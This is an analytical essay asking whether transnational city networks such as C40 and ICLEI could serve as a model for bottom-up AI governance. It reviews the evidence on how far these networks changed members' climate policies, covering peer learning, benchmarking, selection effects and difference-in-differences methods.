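# Whether transnational city networks offer a model for bottom-up AI governance

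## What city networks are and why they are proposed as a model for AI

A city network is a formal association of city governments from several countries. Cities join by choice and run the association themselves, using it to share experience, agree on common standards and lobby national governments and international bodies. Most research on these networks concerns climate policy. In recent years, several networks have also taken up artificial intelligence (AI), advising cities on how to buy it, what to tell residents about it and when not to use it. Some researchers and city officials see this as the beginning of bottom-up AI governance, in which cities can set rules without waiting for a national law or a treaty.

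Scholars usually call a city network of this kind a "transnational municipal network". *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?* (Lot, Goyal and Hoppe, 2025) lists five defining features: the network has more than two member cities, they take part voluntarily, they govern the network themselves, they carry out its goals and decisions, and the network has some degree of formal organisation, typically a secretariat that coordinates the rest. Although the definition includes carrying out the network's decisions, whether members do so in a given case is an open question, since only the city governments have the budgets, staff and legal powers to act on them.

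There is no firm count of city networks. *What do International City Networks Contribute to Global Governance?* (2024) cites earlier counts of 170 and more than 300 networks, with 64 for climate alone. Its definition requires member cities in at least three countries, which excludes twin-town partnerships. Of more than 125 networks on a list published in 2016, 31 no longer existed when the researchers checked.

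A city network differs from a treaty body, whose members are states bound under international law by the agreements they ratify. Cities have no comparable standing. In the Centre for Liveable Cities' *Cities Can Lead the Climate Fight*, the climate network C40 calls its alternative "municipal multilateralism", in which cities earn membership through action, rather than holding a seat by right as states do, and do not negotiate with one another. A trade association is also voluntary, but its members are firms and it exists to advance their commercial interests. A club of AI companies would start out closer to a trade association than to a city network. A national league of cities works inside one country. The National League of Cities' *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026), for example, is written for American local governments, which are all under the same federal law. A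 transnational city network has to make its standards work across many legal systems.

### Four networks

C40 is the most prominent of the climate networks. Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, brought together leaders from 18 megacities in 2005, and by 2006 the group had grown to the 40 cities that gave it its name, according to *Resilient Urban Futures*, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' plan for a grant to the network. C40 now has 96 member cities, according to its *We are a global network of mayors*. Membership is selective and free, and cities must meet a set of Leadership Standards to keep it. For 2025 to 2030, members must carry out climate actions that deliver their 2030 emissions targets and build climate goals into city decision-making, including through climate budgets, and their mayors must press for climate action beyond the city limits. In its May 2026 membership list,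 C40 (2026) classed Dar es Salaam, Delhi, Durban and Vancouver as inactive because they had missed the requirements for twelve months. A city that persistently fails can lose its membership, but expulsion carries no fine or other legal penalty. Three foundations, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and Realdania, provide core funding of just over $15 million a year, the Danish ministry reports, while total spending reached $60.3 million in 2023. Governments and the European Union pay for particular programmes, and C40's *20 years of climate impact* lists Google and IBM among the network's funders and partners. C40's work on AI has concentrated on physical infrastructure, with a pact on data centres that 41 mayors launched in June 2026.

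ICLEI – Local Governments for Sustainability is older, much larger and looser than C40. Local governments founded it in 1990, and it now works with more than 2,500 local and regional governments, according to ICLEI's *AI4Cities*. Towns and regions can join as well as big cities. Members pay an annual fee but face no performance test like C40's, and grants pay for much of the project work. The AI4Cities project brought together European cities that were looking for AI tools to cut emissions from energy and transport. ICLEI Europe (2024) later announced a four-week AI course for 170 environmental and climate officials, in partnership with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to run through 2025 and 2026.

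In August 2026 ICLEI Europe followed the course with a toolkit on responsible AI in urban climate work. *Athens, Barcelona and Stockholm advance climate action with AI* (Andrews, 2026), a report for the trade publication Cities Today, lists the toolkit's eight principles. Cities should be open about the AI they use, treat people fairly, protect personal data, keep humans in charge, build up knowledge of AI, involve residents, limit environmental harm and plan how each system will fit into their long-term work. ICLEI Europe drew these principles from the EU's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and other international frameworks. It also used a literature review, input from 13 experts and 20 urban practitioners, and the experience of city projects backed by Google.org. Checklists sort practices into essential, recommended and advanced, so that a city with two data specialists can start at a different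 point from a city with fifty. Alis-Daniela Torres, who heads the team responsible at ICLEI Europe, told Andrews that cities should begin with transparency and explainability, because accountability, fairness and human oversight depend on them. Before that, Torres said, a city should ask whether it needs AI or whether ordinary statistics or a rule-based system would be enough.

The toolkit is a good example of what a city network produces. Most of its content came from elsewhere, some of it from binding law, and ICLEI Europe turned that material into questions a climate department can answer. Torres said officials were hesitant because they did not know how to apply the AI Act's risk categories to work that people tend to regard as harmless. Guidance can help with that, but cities use the checklists to assess their own projects, and Andrews mentions no outside check on the answers.

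Six large cities founded Eurocities in 1986, and it now has more than 200 members across Europe. It admits mainly cities of at least 250,000 people, is funded by membership fees and EU grants, and devotes much of its effort to lobbying the EU institutions. Members choose whether to take part in its working groups and forums. Its AI work consists mainly of exchanging cases. Eurocities' *How European cities are making AI work for people* (2026) reports that, at the network's Digital Forum in Sofia in April 2026, The Hague said it had decided not to sort job applicants with AI because it judged biased results too likely. Riga described a traffic system in which AI helps prepare the evidence and a police inspector still decides the penalty. City governments at the forum also asked for practical tools, shared examples and help from their peers in applying complex EU legislation. Four months later,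 ICLEI Europe published material close to what they had requested.

The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights is the only one of the four founded to work on digital policy. Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York launched it in 2018, and it has grown to more than fifty cities and networks. According to the Global Cities Hub's profile of the network, *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights*, a city that wants to join must have made a clear political commitment to digital rights and must show that it is developing policies and projects to protect them. Members sign a declaration of five principles, which contains no request for money. The principle on algorithms, in the Coalition's *Our Principles & Declaration*, is that everyone should have understandable and accurate information about the AI systems that affect their lives, and the ability to question and change unfair ones. UN-Habitat, the United Nations'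 agency for cities, supports the Coalition and sits on its board, alongside Eurocities and the worldwide association United Cities and Local Governments. Amsterdam and Barcelona also set up a Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence with CIDOB, a Barcelona research institute on international affairs, to track what cities do with AI and identify obstacles to trustworthy AI.

### Adoption, practice and result

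Cities sign many commitments, so it helps to distinguish three levels of change. Adoption is a formal decision to follow a standard, made through a signature, plan, policy or local law. Practice is what officials and suppliers then do day to day. A result is a measurable effect on the world, such as lower emissions or fewer wrongful decisions about welfare claims.

Copenhagen's public kitchens are an example of all three. They serve around 115,000 meals a day in more than 1,000 institutions, including schools, childcare centres and care homes. The city adopted commitments by signing C40's Good Food Cities Accelerator, a pledge on urban food, and by setting two targets for 2025 in its food strategy, which were to buy 90% organic food and to cut food-related carbon emissions by 25% from their 2018 level. It changed its practice by rewriting menus, training cooks and altering the language of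 its supply contracts. According to C40's annual report for 2024 (C40, 2025), organic food reached 87.4% of purchases, beef and lamb fell by more than half, pork fell by 20%, and purchases of legumes, nuts and seeds rose by over 50%. As a result, the city's food purchases caused roughly 32,000 tons less greenhouse gas, in carbon dioxide equivalent, than five years earlier.

This account is C40's own and a little generous. C40 reports that the city judged its goals met ahead of schedule, though 87.4% falls short of 90%. More important, the food strategy was Copenhagen's, and the figures don't show what C40 contributed beyond what an ambitious city would have done alone. One level also doesn't reliably lead to the next. Lot and colleagues cite earlier research on São Paulo, where international engagement helped bring about a climate law but had limited influence on how the city implemented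 it.

The same distinctions apply to AI. A council adopts a standard when it votes to publish a list of its algorithms. Practice changes if departments file accurate entries and keep them current. The policy achieves a result only if, for example, it spares a resident a wrongful decision.

### The argument for the model

People rarely set out the case for city networks as a model for AI step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

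1. City networks spread standards among their members.
2. Those standards change what members do, beyond what they sign.
3. This happens without binding authority, that is, without any legal power to order a member to act and to penalise it for refusing.
4. The same would hold for AI.

Each of these can fail separately. Networks may mostly attract cities that would have adopted the standard anyway, in which case the standard spreads but the network deserves little of the credit. Cities may sign and carry on as before. Practice may change because a national law or a funder's conditions require it, while the voluntary network is credited. Shared learning, technical help and peer pressure are plausible ways for a network to influence a city without commanding it, but how strong they are is a separate question. AI may also differ from climate policy in what a city controls, since a mayor can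 change the menu in municipal kitchens but cannot retrain a commercial language model.

The premises also cover only the spread of practices, not their results. A network could satisfy all of them and still produce no measurable result if the practices it spreads are the wrong ones or too small to matter. Anyone who wants AI governance to prevent harm therefore also needs evidence about results.

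The political theorist Benjamin Barber argued in 2013 that cities can lead where nations fail. The 2024 study of international city networks treats his book as one of the highly optimistic accounts that scholars should avoid reinforcing. The most developed version of the idea for AI comes from The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, which began a project on "AI localism" in 2020. Its *AI Localism in Practice* sorts the measures that cities and states have taken into seven themes, including non-binding principles, procurement, public engagement, and laws and policies. The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025) argues that global declarations on AI are plentiful but that the real test is implementation, much of which happens in cities.

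According to the same post, local initiatives are rarely monitored or shared across jurisdictions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build on the first premise. The GovLab's remedy is a public repository of examples. This may well help, but the need for one suggests that good local rules do not spread readily on their own.

*Conclusions. Policy Mechanisms, Challenges and Recommendations in Urban AI* (Vidal D'oleo, CIDOB, 2025) notes that local governments are putting algorithmic systems into public services, with growing evidence of unintended harm and poor transparency, yet most of the guiding principles come from national, supranational or global bodies. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights adds a democratic argument in its declaration, which describes cities as "the closest democratic institutions to the people". That would give them a claim to set terms for the systems their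 residents encounter.

All three argue that cities can govern the AI they themselves use as buyers, employers and providers of services. A city network may have no binding authority over The Hague, but The Hague can bar its own personnel department from sorting job applicants by algorithm. The network only has to share the idea, and the reasons for it, with other cities that have the same power over their own offices.

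A much bolder claim, often given the same name, is that city networks show how AI developers could govern themselves. The members would be frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The network would be a voluntary AI safety coalition, a group of developers or governments that agree on safety measures no one can legally enforce. This argument by analogy works only if companies share whatever makes cities keep promises nobody can enforce. Proving the first claim would not establish that. If fifty cities published honest lists of their algorithms, they would show that public bodies can disclose what they run, but not whether a company would hold back a profitable model because its rivals had all agreed to do so.

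## How a network without binding authority could change what its members do

A city network cannot fine a member or send in inspectors, so it can influence a city only if people in city hall choose to act on what it offers. In the research on climate networks, Lot and colleagues found five ways this happens: cities learn from one another, they receive technical help, a subject reaches the local agenda, members measure and report against a common benchmark, and the network applies pressure through recognition or conditions of membership.

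Most of the theory comes from three works. Kern and Bulkeley (2009), in *Cities, Europeanization and Multi-level Governance*, studied the Climate Alliance, Energie-Cités and ICLEI's Cities for Climate Protection campaign, along with six member cities in Britain and Germany. Hakelberg (2011), in *Governing Climate Change by Diffusion*, examined whether such networks speed up diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to another, using data on 274 European cities from 1992 to 2009 and case studies of Hanover and Offenbach. A history of C40 by David Gordon, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, attributes the network's success to the recognition it won for its members. All three works accept that networks cannot command their members, but they disagree about how networks influence them instead.

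### Learning from peers

One city tries something, and the network writes it up or puts the officials responsible in touch with their counterparts in other cities. An official with a similar problem adapts the idea, a council or department head approves it, and staff change what they do.

Hanover learned about local climate policy through the city network ICLEI. While Hanover was bidding to host the EXPO 2000 world's fair, its officials got to know their counterparts in Toronto, the main rival bidder, who were involved in setting up ICLEI. Hanover became a founding member and one of 14 cities in an ICLEI project on urban carbon dioxide emissions, which offered workshops and technical advice on writing a local climate strategy. Reinhard Martinsen, who then headed the city's environmental planning, told Hakelberg that the ideas came mainly from ICLEI because it connected Hanover with the pioneers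 in Canada and Scandinavia. German research institutes had no real experience of local climate work yet.

Hanover adopted its strategy in 1996, but the council had voted to prepare one in 1990, the year local governments founded ICLEI. The network therefore probably influenced the strategy's contents more than the decision to prepare it. By 2005, the city had cut emissions by 7.5%, far short of its 25% target.

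Cities can fail to learn from one another because the success stories that networks circulate usually come from the cities they describe, which want to look good. Municipal staff often told Kern and Bulkeley that they had to find out what lay behind the official story before they could implement anything. Cities were keen to produce examples of best practice, but there was less evidence that other cities followed them directly. Officials often used the examples for inspiration or to win over colleagues.

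Cities may also learn from the wrong city. Gordon, quoted in Columbia University's *A Global Pulse*, writes that exchanges between cities tend to follow historical ties, proximity and common language rather than similar powers and problems or evidence of what works.

### Technical help

A network can also supply a method, an expert or a route to funding, which lets a city do work it could not have done alone. Offenbach was the most indebted city in the state of Hesse and had about €70,000 a year of its own to spend on climate protection. It joined a Climate Alliance working group in which 13 municipalities tested a tool for calculating carbon dioxide emissions, and the network's secretariat and other members helped it compile its emissions inventory. Martinsen said that contacts made through ICLEI and the Climate Alliance helped Hanover raise more than €16 million from EU projects in the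 1990s.

Bidding for such projects takes staff time, so they mainly attract the most active and established members, as Kern and Bulkeley point out. The cities that most need help are often the least able to apply for it. C40 concentrates its support on the Global South, which is partly why Lot and colleagues judged its influence stronger in Bogotá than in Copenhagen. Yet Bogotá's climate plan was weak on implementation, resources and monitoring. The obstacles the study found in the two cities included conflicting national priorities, a shortage of finance and shifts in political power, all of which a network's advisers can do little about.

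### A place on the local agenda

Joining a network can be a symbolic step that takes little effort, but an official or councillor can later cite the membership to argue that the city ought to act. If the council votes to act, that brings staff and money.

Offenbach joined the Climate Alliance in 1998 but did not resolve to write a climate strategy until 2006, and it adopted the strategy in 2010. Sabine Swoboda, the city's climate specialist, told Hakelberg that not much happened in the early years. Membership eventually helped because staff could tell colleagues that the city had joined and should have something to show for it.

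Dependence on that insider is a weakness. Kern and Bulkeley found that where such people are missing or marginal, a network can hardly bring about any local action. A passive city wins no funding or recognition, its politicians see little use in the network, and the network's local advocates lose even more influence. Membership still helped in such cities, since the few advocates often drew legitimacy from it and kept some work going despite budget cuts and political indifference.

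### Benchmarks and reports

In benchmarking, a city measures itself against a common set of steps or indicators. If it falls short, an embarrassed official or mayor tries to close the gap. Cities for Climate Protection set five milestones: count emissions, set a target, write a plan, carry it out and monitor the results. It expected new members to work towards completing them within three years. The Climate Alliance built a benchmark that used 26 indicators to place cities at one of four levels, from beginner to front-runner.

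But a city can decline to take part, or stop once it has written the plan. Swoboda said the Climate Alliance did not require Offenbach to produce anything it could show. Bansard, Pattberg and Widerberg (2017) judged the monitoring provisions of city climate networks "fairly limited". Emissions that a council does not directly control are also harder to measure.

Some national schemes went further. In Switzerland, an independent commission had certified more than 160 municipalities as "Energy Cities" for carrying out at least half of the possible measures. Kern and Bulkeley considered certification the most promising innovation of its kind, but none of the three networks they studied had adopted it. The networks could not require members to be certified, and the cities that volunteer are mostly those with progress to show.

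### Recognition and conditions of membership

In *A Theory of Global Urban Governance Fields*, a chapter of *Cities on the World Stage*, Gordon (2020) observes that many parties claim authority in a voluntary network. Mayors, foundations, companies and international bodies base their claims on money, expertise, reputation or position, but a claim carries weight only when others recognise it. Those who can win recognition for the member cities can get them to defer to their idea of what a leading climate city does. In practice, outsiders start to notice the network and mayors come to value membership. The network then attaches conditions to membership, which cities meet to join or stay.

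Gordon's main case is C40's early history. According to Castán Broto's (2022) review of the book, the Clinton Climate Initiative at first promoted market solutions, while C40's chair emphasised cities' autonomy and lack of resources, and this dispute held the network back. After Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, became chair in 2010, C40 began to tie local projects to measurement and public disclosure. Gordon credits this with winning C40 international recognition, which attracted new members and gave existing ones a common identity. Members' climate activity tripled between 2011 and 2016.

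Activity does not necessarily lower emissions, and Bloomberg also brought money and a famous name. Gordon accepts that these resources mattered but argues that they worked because Bloomberg and New York used them to secure recognition for the cities. The Clinton initiative and C40's earlier chairs had failed to unite the network.

A membership condition only influences mayors who would mind losing membership. In *The evolution of transnational municipal knowledge networks*, Weidenfeld and Clifton describe a resilience network, launched in 2013 with backing from the Rockefeller Foundation, whose sponsors removed cities that did not keep up. Removal may protect the network's reputation, but the network loses most of its influence over the cities furthest behind. Kern and Bulkeley observe that awards such as the Climate Alliance's Climate Star, which honoured 22 of 203 entries in 2004, tend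 to encourage cities that are already active.

Mayors also answer to voters at home. In *The Politics of Accountability in Networked Urban Climate Governance*, Gordon asks why cities that are accountable locally voluntarily make themselves accountable to a global audience as well. Praise from abroad may have little effect when the two audiences want different things.

### Does peer pressure work?

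Hakelberg found no sign that peer pressure leads member cities to adopt climate strategies. Kern and Bulkeley had thought such pressure could be powerful, particularly for laggards, and that networks made too little use of it. If it worked, a city should have become more likely to adopt a strategy the longer it had been a member, and also once about 30% of its fellow members had adopted one. Instead, each extra year of membership was associated with 9.5% lower odds of adoption, and reaching the 30% threshold made no significant difference. Hakelberg concluded that networks work mainly through learning.

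I would not put much weight on that conclusion as a ranking of the two mechanisms.

The case for learning rests partly on ruling out peer pressure, since the statistical model included measures of peer pressure within networks but none that captured learning directly. Cities also left the analysis once they had adopted a strategy, so the long-standing members that remained were increasingly the reluctant ones. Their low odds of adopting a strategy show that any pressure on them was too weak to overcome their reluctance, but not that pressure never works.

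Gordon's account of C40 could still be right. Hakelberg's data end in 2009, just before Bloomberg became chair, and mostly concern open networks that required little of their members. Hakelberg's own interviews also contain evidence of competition for reputation. In one, Martinsen said that environmental work had lifted Hanover, a rather middling city, into the "Champions League". Recognition seems to motivate cities that want to be seen as leaders. There is much less evidence that it motivates other cities, and Kern and Bulkeley called the networks they studied "networks of pioneers for pioneers". However, all six of their case-study cities were leaders, so they did not examine a passive member as closely.

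### Other explanations for a good record

A member city with an impressive record may owe little of it to the network, because it may already have been ahead when it joined. This is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before membership. Six of the 13 European C40 members in Hakelberg's sample had adopted a climate strategy before they joined. A network that picks ambitious cities will have ambitious members whether or not it influences them.

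National policy may also explain what cities did. In 2008 France made climate plans compulsory for municipalities with more than 50,000 inhabitants, and Britain began assessing councils on cuts in local emissions per person. These two countries accounted for 52% of the climate strategies that cities in the sample adopted in 2008 and 2009. In Copenhagen, national progress on wind power and biomass exceeded expectations, and emissions fell considerably faster than the city had planned, according to Lot and colleagues.

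Finally, a city may report better results than it achieves. Lot and colleagues cite research by Wiedmann and others suggesting that C40 cities may systematically under-report their emissions. Benchmarks and awards can add to the temptation to under-report, because they reward the figures a city submits. One remedy is to use data the city did not compile. Lot and colleagues used independent estimates of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, mapped on a grid.

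### Difference-in-differences

Researchers often use difference-in-differences to try to separate a network's effect from these other causes. This method compares the change among members after joining with the change among non-members over the same period. Permanent differences between the groups, such as members being larger or richer, cancel out because the method compares changes instead of levels. A national policy that affects both groups equally also cancels out.

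Take an invented example. In the five years after joining, members cut their emissions by 12%, while non-members cut theirs by 8%. The estimated effect of membership is the difference between the two changes:

$$(-12) - (-8) = -4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The network appears to have produced an extra cut of four points. Now add the five years before joining:

| Invented figures | Five years before joining | Five years after joining |
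| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in members' emissions | −7% | −12% |
| Change in non-members' emissions | −3% | −8% |
| Members' extra cut | 4 points | 4 points |

Members were already pulling ahead of non-members by four points every five years. Both groups cut emissions faster in the second period, perhaps because of a national carbon tax, but the gap between them kept growing at the same rate. If it would have grown at that rate anyway, the network did not contribute to it.

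The first calculation went wrong because it relied on the parallel-trends assumption: without the network, members' emissions would have changed by the same amount, on average, as those of non-members. As a formula:

$$E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{member}] = E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{non-member}]$$

Here $Y(0)$ is what a city's emissions would be if it did not belong to the network, and $E$ is the average across the group. Nobody can observe the left-hand side in full, because the members did join. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' emissions moved in parallel before the members joined. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something other than membership could still have made them diverge later.

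A gap in emissions between members and non-members before joining is also ambiguous. A city may cut emissions to qualify for a selective network, in which case the network caused some of the early improvement. Lot and colleagues found in one analysis that emissions dipped just before cities joined C40, but could not tell whether selection or anticipation explained the dip. Spillovers also distort the comparison, because if non-members copy what members have learned, the network looks less effective than it is.

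### Signs that a network caused a change

Difference-in-differences works best with many cities and several years of data. For a single city, or a policy that only a few cities have adopted, a researcher can look for the traces that a network's influence should leave:

- The city's documents repeat the network's wording, categories or template, especially arbitrary details that two cities would be unlikely to invent separately. Text that both took from the same EU law would not count. Borrowed text is also evidence only about adoption, since officials can copy a plan and never carry it out.
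- The change comes after contact with the network, and cities that had contact earlier tend to move earlier. In Hanover the timing fits ICLEI's influence on the contents of the 1996 strategy better than its influence on the 1990 decision to have one.
- Officials can say what they took, from whom, and what they would have done otherwise. Swoboda was specific in this way about federal funding, saying that Offenbach would have written its climate strategy without the money, but with fewer resources. General praise for a network is weaker evidence, because the city and the network both benefit from a success story.
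- The change is greatest in the areas where the network was active. If a city took part only in a working group on buildings, and its waste and transport policies improved just as much, a new mayor or a national programme is a likelier cause.
- Reluctant cities change as well. A selection effect can easily explain progress among cities that were keen before they joined, but it has more trouble explaining why a city with no earlier interest starts to act soon after joining. Kern and Bulkeley found instead a periphery of passive members that had scarcely changed their behaviour since joining.

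## Whether network members adopt more climate policies

If city networks spread standards, their members should adopt policies they would not have adopted alone. Climate policy has the longest record for testing this, because networks have promoted local climate plans since the early 1990s. Members do adopt more climate policies than other cities, but it is harder to establish how much of the difference the networks caused. The largest estimates come from research that could not measure how keen members already were to act on climate change. The researcher who addressed this problem most directly found a small to moderate effect for one network and none for another.

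### Cities for Climate Protection

ICLEI launched Cities for Climate Protection in 1993, and the programme soon had hundreds of member cities. Members were meant to repeat its five milestones (inventory, target, action plan, implementation and monitoring), improving each time.

A city can reach the first three milestones by producing documents. The fourth requires officials to change what they do, and only the fifth can show results. According to Hakelberg, ICLEI gave new members a toolkit and an expert's guidance on the action plan. Cities that made considerable progress could earn the title "City of Ambition".

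Michele Betsill and Harriet Bulkeley studied how members used the programme in its early years. Richelsen and Hansen's *Strategic Review of International City Climate Networks* (2013) concludes from their research that cities did use the tools they received, especially accounting methods that strengthened the case for projects already under way. But van den Bosch's thesis on four Dutch cities, *TMN in Dutch Cities* (2018), interprets their work as showing that members learned little and changed few policies, and that membership was often symbolic.

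Both accounts could be right. A city that was already replacing its street lights could use ICLEI's method to calculate how much the new lamps reduced carbon dioxide emissions. That would help officials defend the project, even though the idea did not come from the network.

### How large the gap is

In a simple comparison, C40 members were more likely than other cities to have an emissions target. In 2012, 73 cities reported on their climate work to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. Richelsen and Hansen note that 71% of the C40 members had a target, compared with 63% of all the reporting cities. Because the second figure includes the C40 members, the two figures imply that only about half of the non-members had one.

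Hakelberg made a more careful comparison, using the data on 274 European cities. The outcome was whether a city adopted a climate strategy in a given year, and by 2009, 112 of the cities had done so. To make sure that joining came before adoption, Hakelberg used each city's membership in the previous year. In simplified form, the model for a member of the Climate Alliance was:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 2.85\,M - 0.10\,Y + \dots$$

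Here $p$ is the probability that a city adopts a strategy in a given year, $M$ is 1 for members and 0 for other cities, and $Y$ is the number of years the city has spent in networks. The dots stand for the other factors in the model, such as income and national policy. Membership multiplies the odds of adoption by $e^{2.85}$, or about 17, and each year in a network multiplies them by about 0.9.

| Network | Average share of members without a strategy that adopted one each year | Odds multiplier for a new member | Odds multiplier after ten years |
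| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate Alliance | 10.9% | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Cities for Climate Protection | 13.0% | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Energie-Cités | 4.9% | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| C40 | 9.3% | 2.5 (not significant) | – |
| All cities in the sample | 2.8% | – | – |

The first multiplier, 17.3, applies to the odds that a new Climate Alliance member adopts a strategy. For a city with the average yearly chance of 2.8%, it raises the chance to about 33%, roughly twelve times as high. Hakelberg interprets the multiplier as meaning that members were 17 times more likely than the average city to adopt a strategy, which treats odds as probabilities. It falls to 6.4 ten years after a city joins.

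Even so, these are large effects. Joining the Climate Alliance appears to have had more effect than a national law requiring cities to act, which multiplied the odds by 8.6. That would be surprising. The comparison is rough because the legal requirements covered only France and Britain in the last two years of the data, but the networks' figures probably also reflect the enthusiasm of the cities that joined. Hakelberg's model accounted for wealth, energy prices, extreme weather, neighbouring cities, and national and EU support, but it had no measure of local political will, such as the strength of green parties or a city's earlier environmental policies.

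The earliest cases support the same conclusion. In 1992 the sample contained five members of the Climate Alliance, and three of them, Zurich, Basel and Frankfurt, adopted a strategy that year. The network was only two years old, and Hanover took six years to go from its council's decision to a finished strategy, so these three cities had probably started work before the network could influence them much.

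The result for Cities for Climate Protection is also a little circular. Three of its five milestones involve writing, carrying out or monitoring an action plan, so a city that joined had in effect agreed to adopt one. Hakelberg's figures suggest that many members did, but some may have joined because they already wanted a plan.

The data could hardly have shown an effect of C40 membership. Six of the network's European members had a strategy before they joined, which left only seven others. All of these except Warsaw also belonged to another network, and Warsaw still had no strategy in 2009.

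Lee and Koski (2014) studied 57 cities, all members of C40, and tested, among other things, whether those that also belonged to Cities for Climate Protection had gone further in cutting emissions. They used an ordered logit model, which suits outcomes that fall into ranked levels, and measured the possible causes before the outcome. Bansard and colleagues describe the effect as moderately positive. The study can show what a second network added for big, internationally minded cities, but it can't measure the effect of C40 itself because the sample included no cities outside it.

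The solar study by Steffen, Schmidt and Tautorat did include cities outside the networks. They used a financial database and Google Maps to locate large solar power projects within the limits of 512 cities with more than a million inhabitants. As they explain in an article for the research organisation Climate Strategies, investment is an early sign of whether a city's promises are having any effect, since it comes well before emissions fall. It also doesn't depend on what the city reports about itself. Of the five networks and two reporting platforms they tested, only C40 had a positive effect on solar projects.

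This finding is suggestive but fragile. Testing seven memberships at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, if the tests are independent. An earlier conference version, *The Impact of Global Cities' Climate Action* (Steffen, Schmidt and Tautorat, 2017), also found an effect for the Compact of Mayors. Solar investment also depends on private developers, national subsidies and available land, and mayors who attract investors may be more likely to join C40.

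### Whether members would have acted anyway

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that cities concerned about the climate are more likely both to join a network and to pass climate policies (a selection effect). Henn (2025) modelled which of 11,344 cities joined the Global Covenant of Mayors, the largest climate network, between 2008 and 2024, and found that European cities joined at a higher rate than others. A worldwide comparison of members with non-members is therefore also partly a comparison of Europe with everywhere else.

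Hakelberg uses the previous year's membership to establish that cities joined before they adopted a plan, but a city already keen to act may well join a network while drafting its plan. Lee and Koski tested statistically for this kind of selection and found no sign that it had distorted their estimate for Cities for Climate Protection. However, with only 57 cities, their test could easily miss a real distortion.

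Krause (2012), in *An Assessment of the Impact that Participation in Local Climate Networks Has*, confronted the objection most directly. Krause compared American cities in two schemes, ICLEI's Cities for Climate Protection and the Climate Protection Agreement of the US Conference of Mayors, a national association, and used three methods to estimate what members did beyond what they would have done anyway:

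- Propensity score matching pairs each member with non-members that looked equally likely to join, judging by measured characteristics such as size or income. It cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured.
- A Heckman model estimates the decision to join and the policies that followed together, and allows an unmeasured factor, such as an enthusiastic mayor, to influence both. The answer depends on assumptions about how such factors are distributed.
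- An instrumental variable is something that makes a city more likely to join but has no other influence on its policies. The method uses only the part of membership that this variable explains. Its weakness is that a good instrument is hard to find, and researchers cannot fully prove that one is valid.

Krause concluded that ICLEI membership caused small to moderate increases in cities' activity on greenhouse gases, while the mayors' agreement had no such effect. Krause used three methods that rest on different assumptions, so together they provide better evidence than any one of them would. This is also the strongest support for the premise that networks spread standards, though the effect is much smaller than one would expect from Hakelberg's figures.

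If cities already keen on climate policy tended to join both schemes, and the methods had failed to correct for this, the mayors' agreement should have shown an effect too. A likely explanation for the difference is that the agreement was mainly a pledge, whereas ICLEI gave its members a sequence of tasks and help carrying them out. The University of Kansas' *Study finds cities that conducted greenhouse gas emissions inventories moved needle* describes later research, led by Krause, that links the first of those tasks, the emissions inventory, to lower carbon dioxide emissions in American cities. However, a city can make an inventory without joining a network.

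Cities that leave a network offer another test of its influence. ICLEI became a political target in the United States, and its membership there fell substantially between 2010 and 2012. *Back-Pedaling or Continuing Quietly?* (Yi, Krause and Feiock, 2016) compared surveys of American cities from 2010 and 2014 using difference-in-differences, and found that leaving ICLEI had no significant effect on a city's sustainability work.

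This result shows that cities did not need to remain members to keep their policies going, but not whether they needed the network to start them. The network could still have had a lasting effect, because a city that leaves keeps any plan the network helped it write, and its staff keep what they have learned. The cities that left may also have had few achievements to lose. *How US cities dropped climate protection commitments* (Krause, 2015) found that political conservatism led many cities to abandon their commitments, especially where they had achieved few milestones.

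### What officials say they gained

Statistical studies show little about what a network does for a city from day to day, so some researchers have asked the officials. Richelsen and Hansen, who worked for the Danish consultancy COWI, interviewed officials from 13 large cities and staff from six networks for their review. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF), one of C40's core funders, commissioned the review.

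Most of the officials valued quick access to other cities' experience above all. They wanted to hear from a colleague what had gone wrong as well as what had worked. Almost all said membership saved resources, and one credited an American network with saving hundreds of hours. Others said they would have had to hire consultants without the networks, and many said they could not have carried out their projects without the support. None could put a figure on the savings, and a few said there weren't any, because the value lay in sharing their own work.

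These officials were not a neutral sample, because all 13 cities belonged to C40 and its secretariat supplied the contacts. The interviewees were also responsible for working with networks, so they were unlikely to dismiss that work as useless. Evidence that goes against the networks' interests is more convincing. C40 told the reviewers that fewer than 25% of city networks' projects could move between regions in the traditional way. It had responded by mapping mayors' powers and the potential for emissions cuts, so that it could group similar cities and design projects for each group.

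In the Netherlands, by contrast, Van den Bosch found that none of the networks studied had changed the content of a city's climate policy. This master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam covered Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Nijmegen and Tilburg and their membership of C40, Eurocities, ICLEI and the Covenant of Mayors, a European network whose members promise to cut emissions. Van den Bosch read ten to twelve policy documents from each city, dating from 2007 to 2017, and interviewed two officials in each. The cities did not use the networks' tools, and they mostly taught others at the few events they attended. All four regarded themselves as frontrunners and had joined to raise their international profile.

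Eight interviews cannot rule out a subtler influence. Van den Bosch accepts that officials may pick up ideas at an event and forget where they came from. But the officials interviewed had no obvious reason to play down a membership their city had chosen, and the policy documents hardly mentioned the networks.

Evidence from Germany falls in between. *Shaping local response* (Busch, Bendlin and Fenton, 2018) combined a survey of city staff with fieldwork and interviews in seven cities. Of the 136 German cities with more than 50,000 inhabitants that belonged to a climate network, 61 took part in the survey, according to LUCSUS, Lund University's sustainability research centre. Officials used membership mostly inside their own administration, where it helped them win support, set emissions goals and create new posts. Practical help from the networks mattered less. These findings fit Offenbach's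 experience.

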